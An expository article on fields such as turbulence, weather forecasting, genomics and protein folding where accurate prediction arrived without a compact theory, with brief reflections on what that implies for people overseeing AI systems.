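# Scientific fields where accurate prediction arrived without a compact theory, and what they suggest for overseeing AI

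## What a compact theory does, and three ways a field can lack one

A compact theory is a statement that yields a field's predictions and is short enough for a person to learn and reason from. For example, a student can learn Newton's law of gravitation in an afternoon and use it to work out the path of a planet. Some sciences became good at prediction even though no one can reason from a short theory to the answer. Engineers design aircraft for turbulent air, forecasters warn of storms days ahead, geneticists estimate a person's height or risk of disease from DNA, and biologists obtain the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence.

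Overseers, the people who must judge, correct or stop an AI system, want to understand it, and many hope for an explanation of how it works that is short enough to check. If nobody can write one for a large AI system, overseers will have to work without a compact theory, as forecasters and geneticists have for decades.

### A law and a table

Astronomers could predict the motions of the planets long before they had a law of planetary motion, and without needing to know what a planet was or why it moved. In the first millennium BC, Babylonian astronomers watched the sky every night. *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy* (Gray, 2009) describes how they used each planet's own period, the time after which its motion nearly repeats. For Saturn, one such period is 59 years, about the time it takes to circle the sky twice. To predict Saturn's appearances in a coming year, an astronomer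 copied out the records of what it had done 59 years earlier (Steele, 2007).

Newton's law gives the pull F between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

G is a fixed number, the same everywhere. Since force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law of motion), anyone who knows the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies at one moment can work out how they will move next. We can predict Saturn's position next year from either the law or the old records, but only the law works for a comet that no one has seen before. Only the law also lets us work out what would happen if the solar system were different. If the Sun had twice its mass, for example, its pull on the Earth would double. To stay in a circular orbit at its present distance, the Earth would have to move about 1.4 times as fast, and a year would last about 258 days.

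Kepler's ellipses already gave planetary positions very precisely before Newton. Newton's main contribution was a single law that accounted for the orbits as well as falling apples and the tides, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* points out. The example illustrates the difference between prediction and explanation. A prediction is a claim about an outcome, made before anyone has seen it. An explanation is an account of what produces the outcome, good enough to work out how the outcome would change under different conditions.

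Researchers have used neural networks to test whether a sufficiently good predictor must also have found the law. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers by changing them slightly, over and over, until the program's outputs fit a body of data.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets in ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions. They got a different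 nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When they repeated the search with a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, returned to a simplified version of the problem and looked inside the network. They fed it coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions it could use. When it had only the last two, they could read the gravitational force off its internal activity almost perfectly. When it had a hundred, they could read off the dimensions of the ellipse, which is Kepler's description of an orbit, but the force only roughly. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better, because a curve through many points is less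 sensitive to noise, so judging by accuracy would favor the network that represented the force less precisely. The researchers also found the force only because they knew to look for it, and their method would not have revealed Newton's law to someone who had never heard of it.

A similar problem appears in neuroscience. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* reports a 2020 test in which Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel fitted flexible models to artificial data whose source they knew. Some of the models that predicted best were the least like that source.

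### How long an explanation has to be

Explanation size is the length of the shortest description that reproduces a stated behaviour to a stated accuracy. For a swinging pendulum, one could store its position at every instant, or store one equation and the starting conditions and recompute the positions from them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to argue that structure in nature is the same thing as compressibility. The measure goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who expressed the complexity of a behaviour as the size of the smallest program that computes it (Coveney and Highfield, 2020, *From digital hype to analogue reality*). The definition has to include accuracy because a pendulum equation that leaves out air resistance works for the first few swings but fails after an hour, and correcting it makes the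 description longer.

Good play takes far more explaining in some board games than in others. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough for play that no opponent can beat. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instruction books. Any small set leaves out rules that still carry a lot of information about how to play better. If that remains true however cleverly the rules are written, then Go has an irreducibly large explanation, one that nobody can shorten much without making it wrong about the behaviour it explains. Failure to find a short description does not prove that none exists, and there are mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about this.

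Besides the length of a description, Coveney and Highfield discuss a second measure of complexity, the time a computer needs to reach the answer. Even a very short description can be of little use to a person if drawing a prediction from it takes a billion steps.

### Short laws, learned maps and long lists

Turbulence and weather follow short laws whose consequences are hard to work out. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and physicists have had them since the mid-19th century, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) recounts. More than a century later, *The transition to turbulence* (Swinney and Gollub, 1978) still called the change from smooth to turbulent flow an enigma, because the equations were intractable. People know even the loss of pressure along a kitchen water pipe "by experience, not by reasoning",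 in the words of Bhavana's *Fluid Mathematics*. A weather forecaster starts from the same physics, with heat and moisture added, and has a computer step the equations forward from today's measurements. The forecast is derived from the law, but through too many arithmetic steps for a person to follow.

Newton's theory of gravity has the same difficulty with three bodies. Coveney and Highfield note that Henri Poincaré showed in 1889 that the motion of the Sun, Moon and Earth together has no exact pencil-and-paper solution. So even the standard example of a compact theory is compact only for some questions.

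With proteins, scientists knew the physical principle but couldn't do the calculation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. In principle, one can work out the fold from the sequence of the chain alone. Richards (1991), in *The Protein Folding Problem*, asked why nobody had managed to do this in practice. Paul Dirac had remarked decades earlier that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry but that the equations were much too complicated to solve. As late as 2020, Coveney and Highfield wrote that nobody had convincingly predicted the boiling point of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

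AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, succeeded by learning to map protein sequences to shapes from structures that laboratories had already worked out. The Transmitter describes the result as extraordinary accuracy without any model that a person could understand and reason from. Unlike a conventional weather forecast, which is calculated using the law, AlphaFold got its parameters from fitting data, and the law explains why there was something to learn.

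Genomics may lack even the short law. Animal breeders saw patterns in the traits of offspring long before Mendel, as Vafa and colleagues mention. Mendel's own theory is compact, and where a single gene controls a trait, it makes the odds easy to calculate. But height and the risk of most common diseases depend on thousands of places in the genome, each of which pushes the trait up or down by a very small amount. A predictor is essentially a list of those places with a weight for each, and using it requires only addition. Nobody has a principle from which the weights follow, and there may be none to find if the weights only reflect many separate accidents of biochemistry and ancestry.

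### The objection from fluid dynamics

A fluid dynamicist would object to describing turbulence and weather as prediction without theory. The Navier–Stokes equations are a very good theory, and conventional forecasts work because of them. Coveney and Highfield went further in 2020. They argued that a method that only fits curves to data may predict well between the cases it was fitted to, but that nobody should rely on it far beyond them, because it does not capture the mechanism. The later record of neural networks in protein structure and weather tests that claim.

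The objection is right that a theory exists. Like Newton's law, the equations apply to cases nobody has measured, so a modeller can work out what a warmer sea would do to a storm by changing the temperature and running the calculation again. Without waiting for observations, the modeller can also reject a forecast in which air vanishes, because it violates the equations. A geneticist, however, can check a list of weights only by trying it on people whose traits are already on record.

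Turbulence and weather therefore have known laws, but they lack a short explanation leading from those laws to an outcome, one that would let a person see why a particular pipe loses so much pressure or why a particular storm turned north. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who can compute an outcome without seeing the reason for it understands it. Either way, having the laws makes a large practical difference to an overseer, because a person with a law and a slow computer can calculate what would happen if conditions changed, which a person with only a record of past cases often cannot do.

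### Where a neural network fits

Lillicrap and Kording observed in 2019 that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training stores the network's knowledge in millions of weights. Engineers can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, which gives them a more complete description than anyone will ever have of the atmosphere or a living cell. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that they knew no one who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Researchers have since explained parts of some networks, but no large network as a whole.

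A network's output, like the weather, results from a few simple operations repeated an enormous number of times, and the only general way to find out what they produce is to run them. But the equations of a fluid are the same at every point, whereas a network's weights differ from one another. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point about brains, arguing that physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas brain cells are not.

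The protein comparison starts from the short recipe. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a proposal to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning rule, and to treat its particular computations as emerging from these. The problem is that nobody can make the training data compact. An explanation of how a network sees would have to include ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and few people would accept such an explanation.

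Lillicrap and Kording's main argument suggests that neural networks resemble the genome, because much of the information a capable system needs is a long list of particular facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No principle generates facts like these, so a network that uses them has to store them. When they wrote, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either. In one respect, a network may be even harder to describe compactly than the genome. A genetic predictor adds up its contributions, while a network's weights act through one another, layer after layer, so the network could combine a very long list with a very long calculation.

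The planetary networks are a reason not to settle on that answer too early. The orbits they learned from followed a short law, and Liu and colleagues found that law's central quantity inside a suitably restricted network. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes the middle position that such systems often track real regularities but unify them only weakly. Some behaviours of a single network may also be more like tic-tac-toe and others more like Go. For the behaviours that overseers worry about most, such as deception, nobody yet knows whether the atmosphere, the protein or the genome is the right comparison.

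## Turbulence since 1883: known equations, fitted models and a proof in 2026

In 1883 the engineer Osborne Reynolds let water run out of a tank through a glass tube and fed a thin thread of dye into the middle of the stream. At low speed the thread ran straight down the tube. When he opened the valve further, the thread broke up some way from the inlet and colour filled the rest of the tube. By the light of an electric spark he could see that the blur consisted of distinct curls. He tried tubes of different widths and water at different temperatures, and found that one number governed the change:

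Re = U D / ν

U is the average speed, D is the diameter of the tube and ν is the fluid's viscosity (its internal friction divided by its density). The Reynolds number compares the time friction takes to even out the speed across the tube with the time the fluid takes to travel one diameter. For water moving at one metre per second in a household pipe 2 cm wide, it is about 20,000.

This number does not determine when turbulence begins. Reynolds kept the flow smooth up to about 13,000 by letting the water stand for hours. When researchers in Manchester repeated the experiment with his apparatus a century later, vibration from street traffic made the thread break up at a lower value. In 2011, Marc Avila and colleagues found that turbulence in a pipe sustains itself above about 2,040, by comparing how fast turbulent patches die out with how fast they split in two.

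### The missing equations

Reynolds already had the law. For a fluid that does not compress, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid moving at velocity u. The right side gives the forces on it: pressure (p, divided by density), friction, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation keeps the parcel's volume constant. Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change in space.

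An engineer sizing a pump does not need to know about every curl, only the average flow. In 1895 Reynolds therefore wrote the velocity as a mean plus a fluctuation, u = U + u′, where the fluctuation averages to zero, and averaged the equations term by term. Most terms simply turn into their own averages, but products do not. Suppose a speed alternates between 1 and 3. Its average is 2, but the average of its square is 5, and not 4. The extra 1 is the average square of the fluctuation. The same thing happens to (u·∇)u, and the averaged equation for each direction i is

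∂Uᵢ/∂t + Uⱼ ∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ = −∂P/∂xᵢ + ν∇²Uᵢ − ∂⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩/∂xⱼ

with a sum over the three directions j, and angle brackets for an average. The last term is new. It acts on the mean flow like an additional friction, and engineers call it the Reynolds stress. Near the wall of a pipe, eddies carry fast water towards the wall and slow water away from it, so the wall drags on the stream much harder than it would in smooth flow.

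Averaging gives four equations (three for momentum, one for volume) but ten unknowns: the mean pressure, the three mean velocities and the six components of the Reynolds stress. Multiplying the original equation by a fluctuation and averaging again gives an equation for ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩, but the nonlinear term then produces averages of three fluctuations, ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′uₖ′⟩, which are also unknown. The equations for those contain averages of four, and so on without end. This is called the closure problem. The averages depend on detail that averaging removed, so there are always more unknowns than equations, and somebody has to assume a further relation.

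### Kolmogorov's theory of the small eddies

Turbulence does have a famous compact theory, published in 1941 by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, whose later work on complexity lies behind the notion of explanation size. He built on an older picture in which large eddies break into smaller ones, and then still smaller ones, until friction turns their motion into heat. Let ε be the energy per kilogram of fluid that passes down this cascade each second. Kolmogorov assumed that at a high Reynolds number, the shape of the pipe or wing that stirred the fluid does not affect the statistics of small eddies. Those statistics then depend only on ε and the viscosity ν. In the middle of the cascade, where friction does not yet matter, they depend on ε alone.

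The units do the rest. Write E(k) for the energy in eddies of wavenumber k (a large k means a small eddy). E has units of m³/s², ε of m²/s³ and k of 1/m, and only one combination fits:

E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

Experiments put the constant C at about 1.5. Friction takes over at the size η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), the only length that one can build from ν and ε. Kolmogorov also derived a result from the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. Take two points a distance r apart along a line, and let δu be the difference in velocity along that line. Then

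⟨δu³⟩ = −(4/5) ε r

This 4/5 law has no adjustable constant, though its derivation assumes that the turbulence is statistically the same everywhere and in all directions, and that the energy loss does not vanish as friction becomes very small. In 1962 Grant, Stewart and Moilliet published measurements from a tidal channel in British Columbia that followed the −5/3 law across a roughly thousandfold range of eddy sizes.

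The theory holds for both oceans and jet exhausts because it leaves out the large eddies, which differ from one shape to the next, and covers only averages over small ones. It does not give the drag on a car or the place on a wing where the air stops following the surface, since those depend on the large eddies.

The physicist Lev Landau objected that even the averages could not be universal, because the rate of energy loss, ε, varies from place to place in a pattern that depends on how the large eddies stir the fluid. If ε is 1 everywhere in one fluid, while in another it is 2 in half the volume and 0 in the rest, the two fluids have the same mean ε. But the average of ε^(2/3) is 1 in the first and about 0.79 in the second, so C can't be the same in both. The objection doesn't affect the 4/5 law, which contains ε to the first power and so depends only on the mean.

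Later measurements supported Landau. Kolmogorov's theory implies that the average of δu raised to the power p grows with distance as r^(p/3). For p = 6 that gives an exponent of 2, but experiments give about 1.8. At a thousandth of the size of the largest eddies, this difference makes the average of δu⁶ roughly four times the theoretical value. Violent bursts are more common than the theory allows, which researchers call intermittency. In 1962 Kolmogorov proposed a correction that lowers the exponent to p/3 − μp(p−3)/18, with μ fitted at about 0.2. It fits the data for moderate p but not for large p. In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque published a formula that matches the data well with no fitted number, but they obtained it by assuming a shape for the most intense eddies, not from the equations of motion.

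### The cost of calculating everything

Kolmogorov's theory does say exactly how hard it is to do without a theory. A simulation that assumes nothing needs a grid fine enough to hold the smallest eddies. The large eddies, of size L and speed U, supply energy at a rate of about U³/L. Putting this into the formula for η gives

L/η ≈ Re^(3/4)

That is the number of grid points along one edge of the box, so a three-dimensional grid needs about Re^(9/4) points. At Re = 10⁶, which a car reaches at town speeds, this is about 3 × 10¹³ points. Storing three velocity components and a pressure at each point takes about a petabyte for a single instant, and the number of time steps also grows with Re. An airliner's wing, at a Reynolds number of about 50 million, needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ points.

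In 2025, P. K. Yeung and colleagues reported turbulence simulations with 35 trillion grid points, run on Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers. These simulations only just reached the scale of the car example, and they modeled a periodic box with no walls rather than a car.

### How engineers predicted anyway

The oldest method of predicting a flow is to test a scale model. If we measure lengths in units of the object's size and speeds in units of the oncoming flow's speed, the Navier–Stokes equations contain only one parameter, the Reynolds number (Re). Two flows around the same shape with the same Re are therefore the same flow at different scales, so engineers can use the equations, without solving them, to predict the forces on a full-sized aircraft from measurements on a small model in a wind tunnel.

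The method is harder to use when a second number must also match. A one-tenth model of a car doing 100 km/h needs air at 1,000 km/h to match Re, and air compresses at that speed, unlike the air around the real car. Tunnel builders avoid this by using compressed or very cold gas, which costs more. Ship designers have a harder problem, because a small hull in water cannot match both the friction and the waves of a large one. A tunnel also tests only the shape someone has built. Kovac's *What does OpenAI's blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?* quotes Justin Beroz, who heads a company that specialises in turbulence, as estimating that wind-tunnel work takes up roughly half the time and half the cost of developing a new airliner, which can run to ten years and $30 billion. Beroz has a commercial interest in that estimate because he is selling better software, but companies build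 wind tunnels because they need them.

For pipes, engineers measured once and wrote the answers down. The pressure lost along a pipe of length ℓ is

Δp = f (ℓ/D) (ρU²/2)

where ρ is the density and f a friction factor. In 1944 Lewis Moody published a chart of f against the Reynolds number and the roughness of the wall, and it is still in use. For the household pipe above, if its walls are smooth, f is about 0.027, and the loss is about 660 pascals per metre. If the flow had stayed smooth, theory would give f = 64/Re, and the loss would be 80 pascals. The chart is good to around ten per cent. It covers straight round pipes with steady flow, and every bend and valve needs a table of its own.

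To predict the flow around a shape that nobody has built, engineers need a closure. Joseph Boussinesq suggested in 1877 that eddies mix momentum as friction does, but more strongly, so that −⟨u′v′⟩ = νₜ dU/dy, where U is the mean speed, y is the distance from the wall and νₜ is an "eddy viscosity". The eddy viscosity is a property of the flow, not the fluid, so engineers need a separate model for it. Ludwig Prandtl proposed in 1925 that a lump of fluid travels some distance l, the mixing length, before it blends in with its surroundings, which gives νₜ = l² |dU/dy|. Near a wall he took l to be proportional to y. If the stress there is constant, then dU/dy = constant/y, and the mean speed grows as the logarithm of the distance from the wall. This matches measurements when the ratio l/y is fitted at about 0.4.

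Away from walls, the modeller has to guess a new l for each kind of flow. Prandtl's formula also predicts no mixing at the centre of a pipe, where the mean speed profile is flat, although eddies do mix the water there.

The k–ε model, which Brian Launder and his colleagues developed in the early 1970s, calculates the mixing instead of asking for it. It follows two quantities through the flow: k, the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram, and ε, the rate at which they lose it. From these it takes νₜ = C_μ k²/ε. With P for the rate at which the mean flow feeds energy to the eddies, the two extra equations are

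Dk/Dt = P − ε + ∇·[(ν + νₜ/σₖ)∇k]

Dε/Dt = (ε/k)(C₁P − C₂ε) + ∇·[(ν + νₜ/σ_ε)∇ε]

The usual constants are C_μ = 0.09, C₁ = 1.44, C₂ = 1.92, σₖ = 1.0 and σ_ε = 1.3. C_μ comes from measurements near walls, where the Reynolds stress is about 0.3 times k, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. C₂ comes from how turbulence dies away behind a grid of bars, and C₁ is set so that the model reproduces Prandtl's logarithm. The equation for k follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, apart from its last term. The equation for ε is mostly built by analogy with the equation for k, and its constants are a compromise. For example, C₂ = 1.92 makes k behind a grid fall as time to the power −1.09, while experiments give an exponent nearer −1.3.

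The k–ε model's five constants were fitted to a few simple flows and work for a large part of industrial practice, but the model fails in known cases. It predicts the spread of a flat jet about right but makes a round jet spread at least a quarter too fast, and retuning the constants for the round jet spoils the prediction for the flat one. It also tends to keep air attached to a surface where the flow actually separates, and so misses a stall. In a straight duct with a square cross-section, turbulence drives slow swirls into the corners. The model predicts none, because no choice of a single eddy viscosity can produce them.

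Large-eddy simulation relies on fewer assumptions, because the computer calculates the motion of the large eddies step by step on a grid and uses a formula only for those too small for the grid. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky devised the first such formula in 1963 for models of the atmosphere. It contains one constant, which Douglas Lilly calculated from Kolmogorov's spectrum as about 0.17, though modellers found that 0.1 worked better in flows between walls. Kolmogorov's theory describes the small eddies, so the approach is well founded in open air. Close to a wall, however, even the important eddies are tiny, so modellers must either use a grid fine enough to capture them, which takes enormous computing power, or add another fitted model.

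### Learned closures

In all of these closures, a person chose the form and fitted a handful of numbers. A neural network can do both if it is trained on detailed simulations to predict the Reynolds stress. Julia Ling, Andrew Kurzawski and Jeremy Templeton (2016), in *Reynolds Averaged Turbulence Modelling Using Deep Neural Networks with Embedded Invariance*, trained one on six flows and built it so that turning the coordinate axes could not change the physics of the answer. They tested it on a square duct and a wavy wall. The network predicted the corner swirls that an eddy viscosity cannot produce, and the region behind each wave where the flow separates. However, the training set already included a duct at a different Reynolds number.

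Unfamiliar flows have been the weak point ever since. Philippe Spalart, co-author of one of the most widely used closures in aeronautics, wrote in *An Old-Fashioned Framework for Machine Learning in Turbulence Modeling* (2023) that machine learning had not yet succeeded in his field and that many published models were unusable, some because of severe overfitting. In one common failure, a network trained to correct the closure where air separates from a surface also changes it where the flow stays attached and the original formula was right.

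Chenyu Wu, Shaoguang Zhang and Yufei Zhang (2025) tried to correct this failure in *Development of a Generalizable Data-Driven Turbulence Model*. They started from a standard two-equation closure, worked out what correction would make it match two separated flows (over a hump and over a rounded step), and multiplied the correction by a function that switches it off in attached layers near a wall. Then they searched for a short algebraic formula for the correction, instead of using a neural network. The formula improved on the original closure for a series of hills, an airfoil and two car-like bodies, none of which it was fitted to, and left attached flow as accurate as before. A second formula, fitted the same way but without the switch, did about as well on separated flows but made predictions of attached flows less accurate. The switch made the difference, and it came from human knowledge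 of where the original closure was reliable. All the test flows involved separation of a broadly similar kind, so these results do not show how the formula would perform in, say, a swirling combustion chamber.

In *Machine Learning Building-Block-Flow Wall Model for Large-Eddy Simulation*, Adrián Lozano-Durán and H. Jane Bae (2023) assumed that the flow near any wall resembles a blend of a few simple flows. In their model, one network identifies the blend and a second predicts the friction at the wall. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, which falls where the flow resembles nothing in the training set. On two realistic aircraft shapes, the model matched or beat the conventional formula. The score does not correct a bad prediction, but an engineer who sees a low score can go back to wind-tunnel tests.

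### The blow-up proofs of 2026

Whatever closure they use, engineers assume that the underlying Navier–Stokes equations have sensible solutions, but nobody had proved it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether the equations, starting from a smooth flow, could drive the speed at some point to infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, modified the term (u·∇)u while preserving the conservation of energy and nearly all the known limits on the term's size, and showed that the modified equations blow up. No proof of good behaviour could therefore rest on those properties alone, and Tao wrote that he increasingly believed the true equations blow up too.

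They do. In September 2026 an internal AI system at OpenAI proved this for a fluid under an outside force, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved it, with heavy use of AI, for a fluid with no outside force.

Much of the argument that followed the September proof was about the force it uses. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force confined to a limited region of space and time. The official problem has four versions, and the two that ask for a breakdown allow such a force, so the proof settles the problem as posed. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), around 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

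The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and shoots out along its axis, growing thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2) and its speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 0.01. Each time τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and slightly more than 100 times faster. The core's energy still goes to zero because its volume shrinks so quickly.

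Any flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as whatever is left over when the other terms are added up. The hard part is keeping that remainder smooth while the speed goes to infinity. In the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside, the remainder at first goes to infinity too. The proof cancels it by adding rapidly oscillating pulses. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but the products of those velocities do not, so the pulses carry momentum to where the balance lacks it. This momentum transfer is the Reynolds stress of 1895. Engineers have to guess the stress for a given flow, whereas the proof chooses pulses that produce the required stress.

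Many specialists found the force unsatisfying. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved within ten days that the blow-up disappears without the force, so no extension of the method could solve the unforced problem. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the prize question was settled but the main question remained open. The November proof answered the main question using a different method. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a computer build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

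Beroz told Kovac that "not much" changes for engineers. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules, as Quanta Magazine notes. A real vortex would also approach the speed of sound long before its speed became infinite, and the assumption that the fluid does not compress would fail. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations were always an approximation with a range in which they are good enough, and the contrived flow of the September proof lies far outside that range. Tao (2026), writing days before that proof appeared, expected that a blow-up would not radically change how anyone models weather or climate, because practitioners already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do. The proofs also do not close Reynolds's averaged equations, which still contain six unknown stresses, and the k–ε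 model still has its five constants.

Buckmaster told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for complicated flows, and then better models of turbulence and lift. But that benefit would have to come from the ideas in a proof, not from knowing that a statement is true. Two weeks after OpenAI released its 166-page manuscript, mathematicians told NPR that they believed it but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not separate the important parts from the routine ones.

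In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post about earlier work by Alpöge and Buckmaster on simpler equations, Tao (2026) called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks rewriting an AI-generated proof that they described as the worst write-up they had ever seen. Outsiders rewrote the September proof. Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) explains readably how the vortex is built, using a new and simpler model of its core. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which followed in November, covers the pulses. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics. They contributed an account that people can follow, which arrived about two months after the proof.

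On 20 November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that day's results from most to least "digested" by people. The first was a blow-up proof for fluids without friction or outside force, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which people can read and a computer has checked. The second was the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, which also has a Lean version. Tao judged its general strategy clear but thought the paper still needed proper writing. Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, reports that Buckmaster posted it unpolished because he and Alpöge felt they could not risk waiting. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, says it is 79 pages long, excluding the numerical calculation on which it depends. Alpöge's proof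 of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, was last on Tao's list and at that point existed only as computer code.

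## Weather forecasting by equations, 1904 to 2022

At the start of the 20th century, forecasters drew weather maps by hand and judged from experience where storms would go. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather instead, by determining the present state of the atmosphere from observations and then using the laws of physics to work out how it would change (Lynch, 2007, *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*). He named seven quantities that describe the air at any point (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of the wind) and seven equations that link them. One of the equations, the second law of thermodynamics, was the wrong choice, and he needed an equation for water vapour in its place. He also had no practical way to solve the equations numerically, so he worked with charts.

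Lewis Fry Richardson, who joined Britain's Meteorological Office in 1913, decided to calculate the weather from equations. His colleagues kept an index of old weather maps, looked for one that resembled today's, and expected the weather to develop as it had then. Babylonian astronomers had predicted Saturn's movements in the same way. Richardson pointed out that modern astronomers make very accurate predictions without assuming that the sky ever repeats itself, and he saw no reason to expect a weather map to recur either.

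### Richardson's forecast and the first computer forecasts

Richardson took the observations for the morning of 20 May 1910 and calculated by hand how the pressure and wind would change over six hours at two points in central Europe. His calculation, published in a 1922 book, gave a rise in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals (hPa), but the actual pressure had hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and a violent storm changes it by a few tens of hPa in a day.

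Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. The two flows almost cancel, and a small error in the winds can be larger than the difference between them. If the wind at every height blows into one side of a 200 km wide square 1.3 metres per second faster than it blows out of the other, the pressure rises at a rate of 145 hPa in six hours. In the real atmosphere, the extra pressure soon pushes the air out again as a fast wave. Richardson's starting winds and pressures were out of balance in this way, and he extended the momentary rate of change over six hours.

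Richardson took only one time step, so American Scientist rejects the popular explanation that his forecast failed because of numerical instability, in which errors build up because the time steps are too long. Lynch programmed a computer with Richardson's method and data and got 145.4 hPa. When he filtered the fast waves out of the starting data and ran the same program, he got a fall of 0.9 hPa. Richardson's equations were right although his forecast was useless, and because he had printed the whole calculation, someone else could find the fault decades later.

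The first computer forecasts avoided the problem by leaving things out. Jule Charney, who led a project that the mathematician John von Neumann had started at Princeton, simplified the equations so that the fast waves could not occur. For a single level of the atmosphere, only one equation remains:

D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has because the Earth turns, and D/Dt is the rate of change for a moving parcel of air. In the northern hemisphere, air that moves north gains f, so it must lose ζ, and its path bends back south. In 1950 Charney's group solved this equation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, for a grid of 19 by 16 points. They worked for 33 days and nights and made four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute.

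In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) recreated all four forecasts and compared them with persistence, the assumption that tomorrow's map will look like today's. By average error, the forecasts were better in one case, worse in another and about equal in two. By a score based on pressure gradients, which drive the wind, they were clearly better in three. Few meteorologists had expected so much from one equation, and the first models with several levels did worse. The United States began routine computer forecasts in May 1955, but according to *Before 1955*, they took well over a decade to become more accurate than human forecasters.

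### Lorenz and the limits of prediction

Better computers and more observations might have extended forecasts indefinitely. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, gave a reason to doubt it in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963). He reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how fast the fluid turns over, Y and Z describe its temperature, and σ, r and b are fixed numbers. Nothing in the system is random, but the solutions Lorenz computed never settled into a repeating pattern, and two that started from nearly the same values ended up far apart.

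He explained why with an even simpler rule, which takes a number M between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below ½, and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above ½. Starting from 0.1, eight steps lead to 0.4. Starting from 0.101, they lead to 0.144. The initial difference of 0.001 has doubled eight times, to 0.256. With a starting error a thousand times smaller, one could predict about ten more steps. Prediction in such systems, which mathematicians call chaotic, has no fixed limit, but each further step requires halving the starting error again.

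Lorenz also noticed that someone who didn't know the three equations could have predicted the system from data. Each peak in Z almost exactly determines the height of the next, so a graph of past peaks is enough. Errors double with this method as they do with the equations, so both lose accuracy for the same reason.

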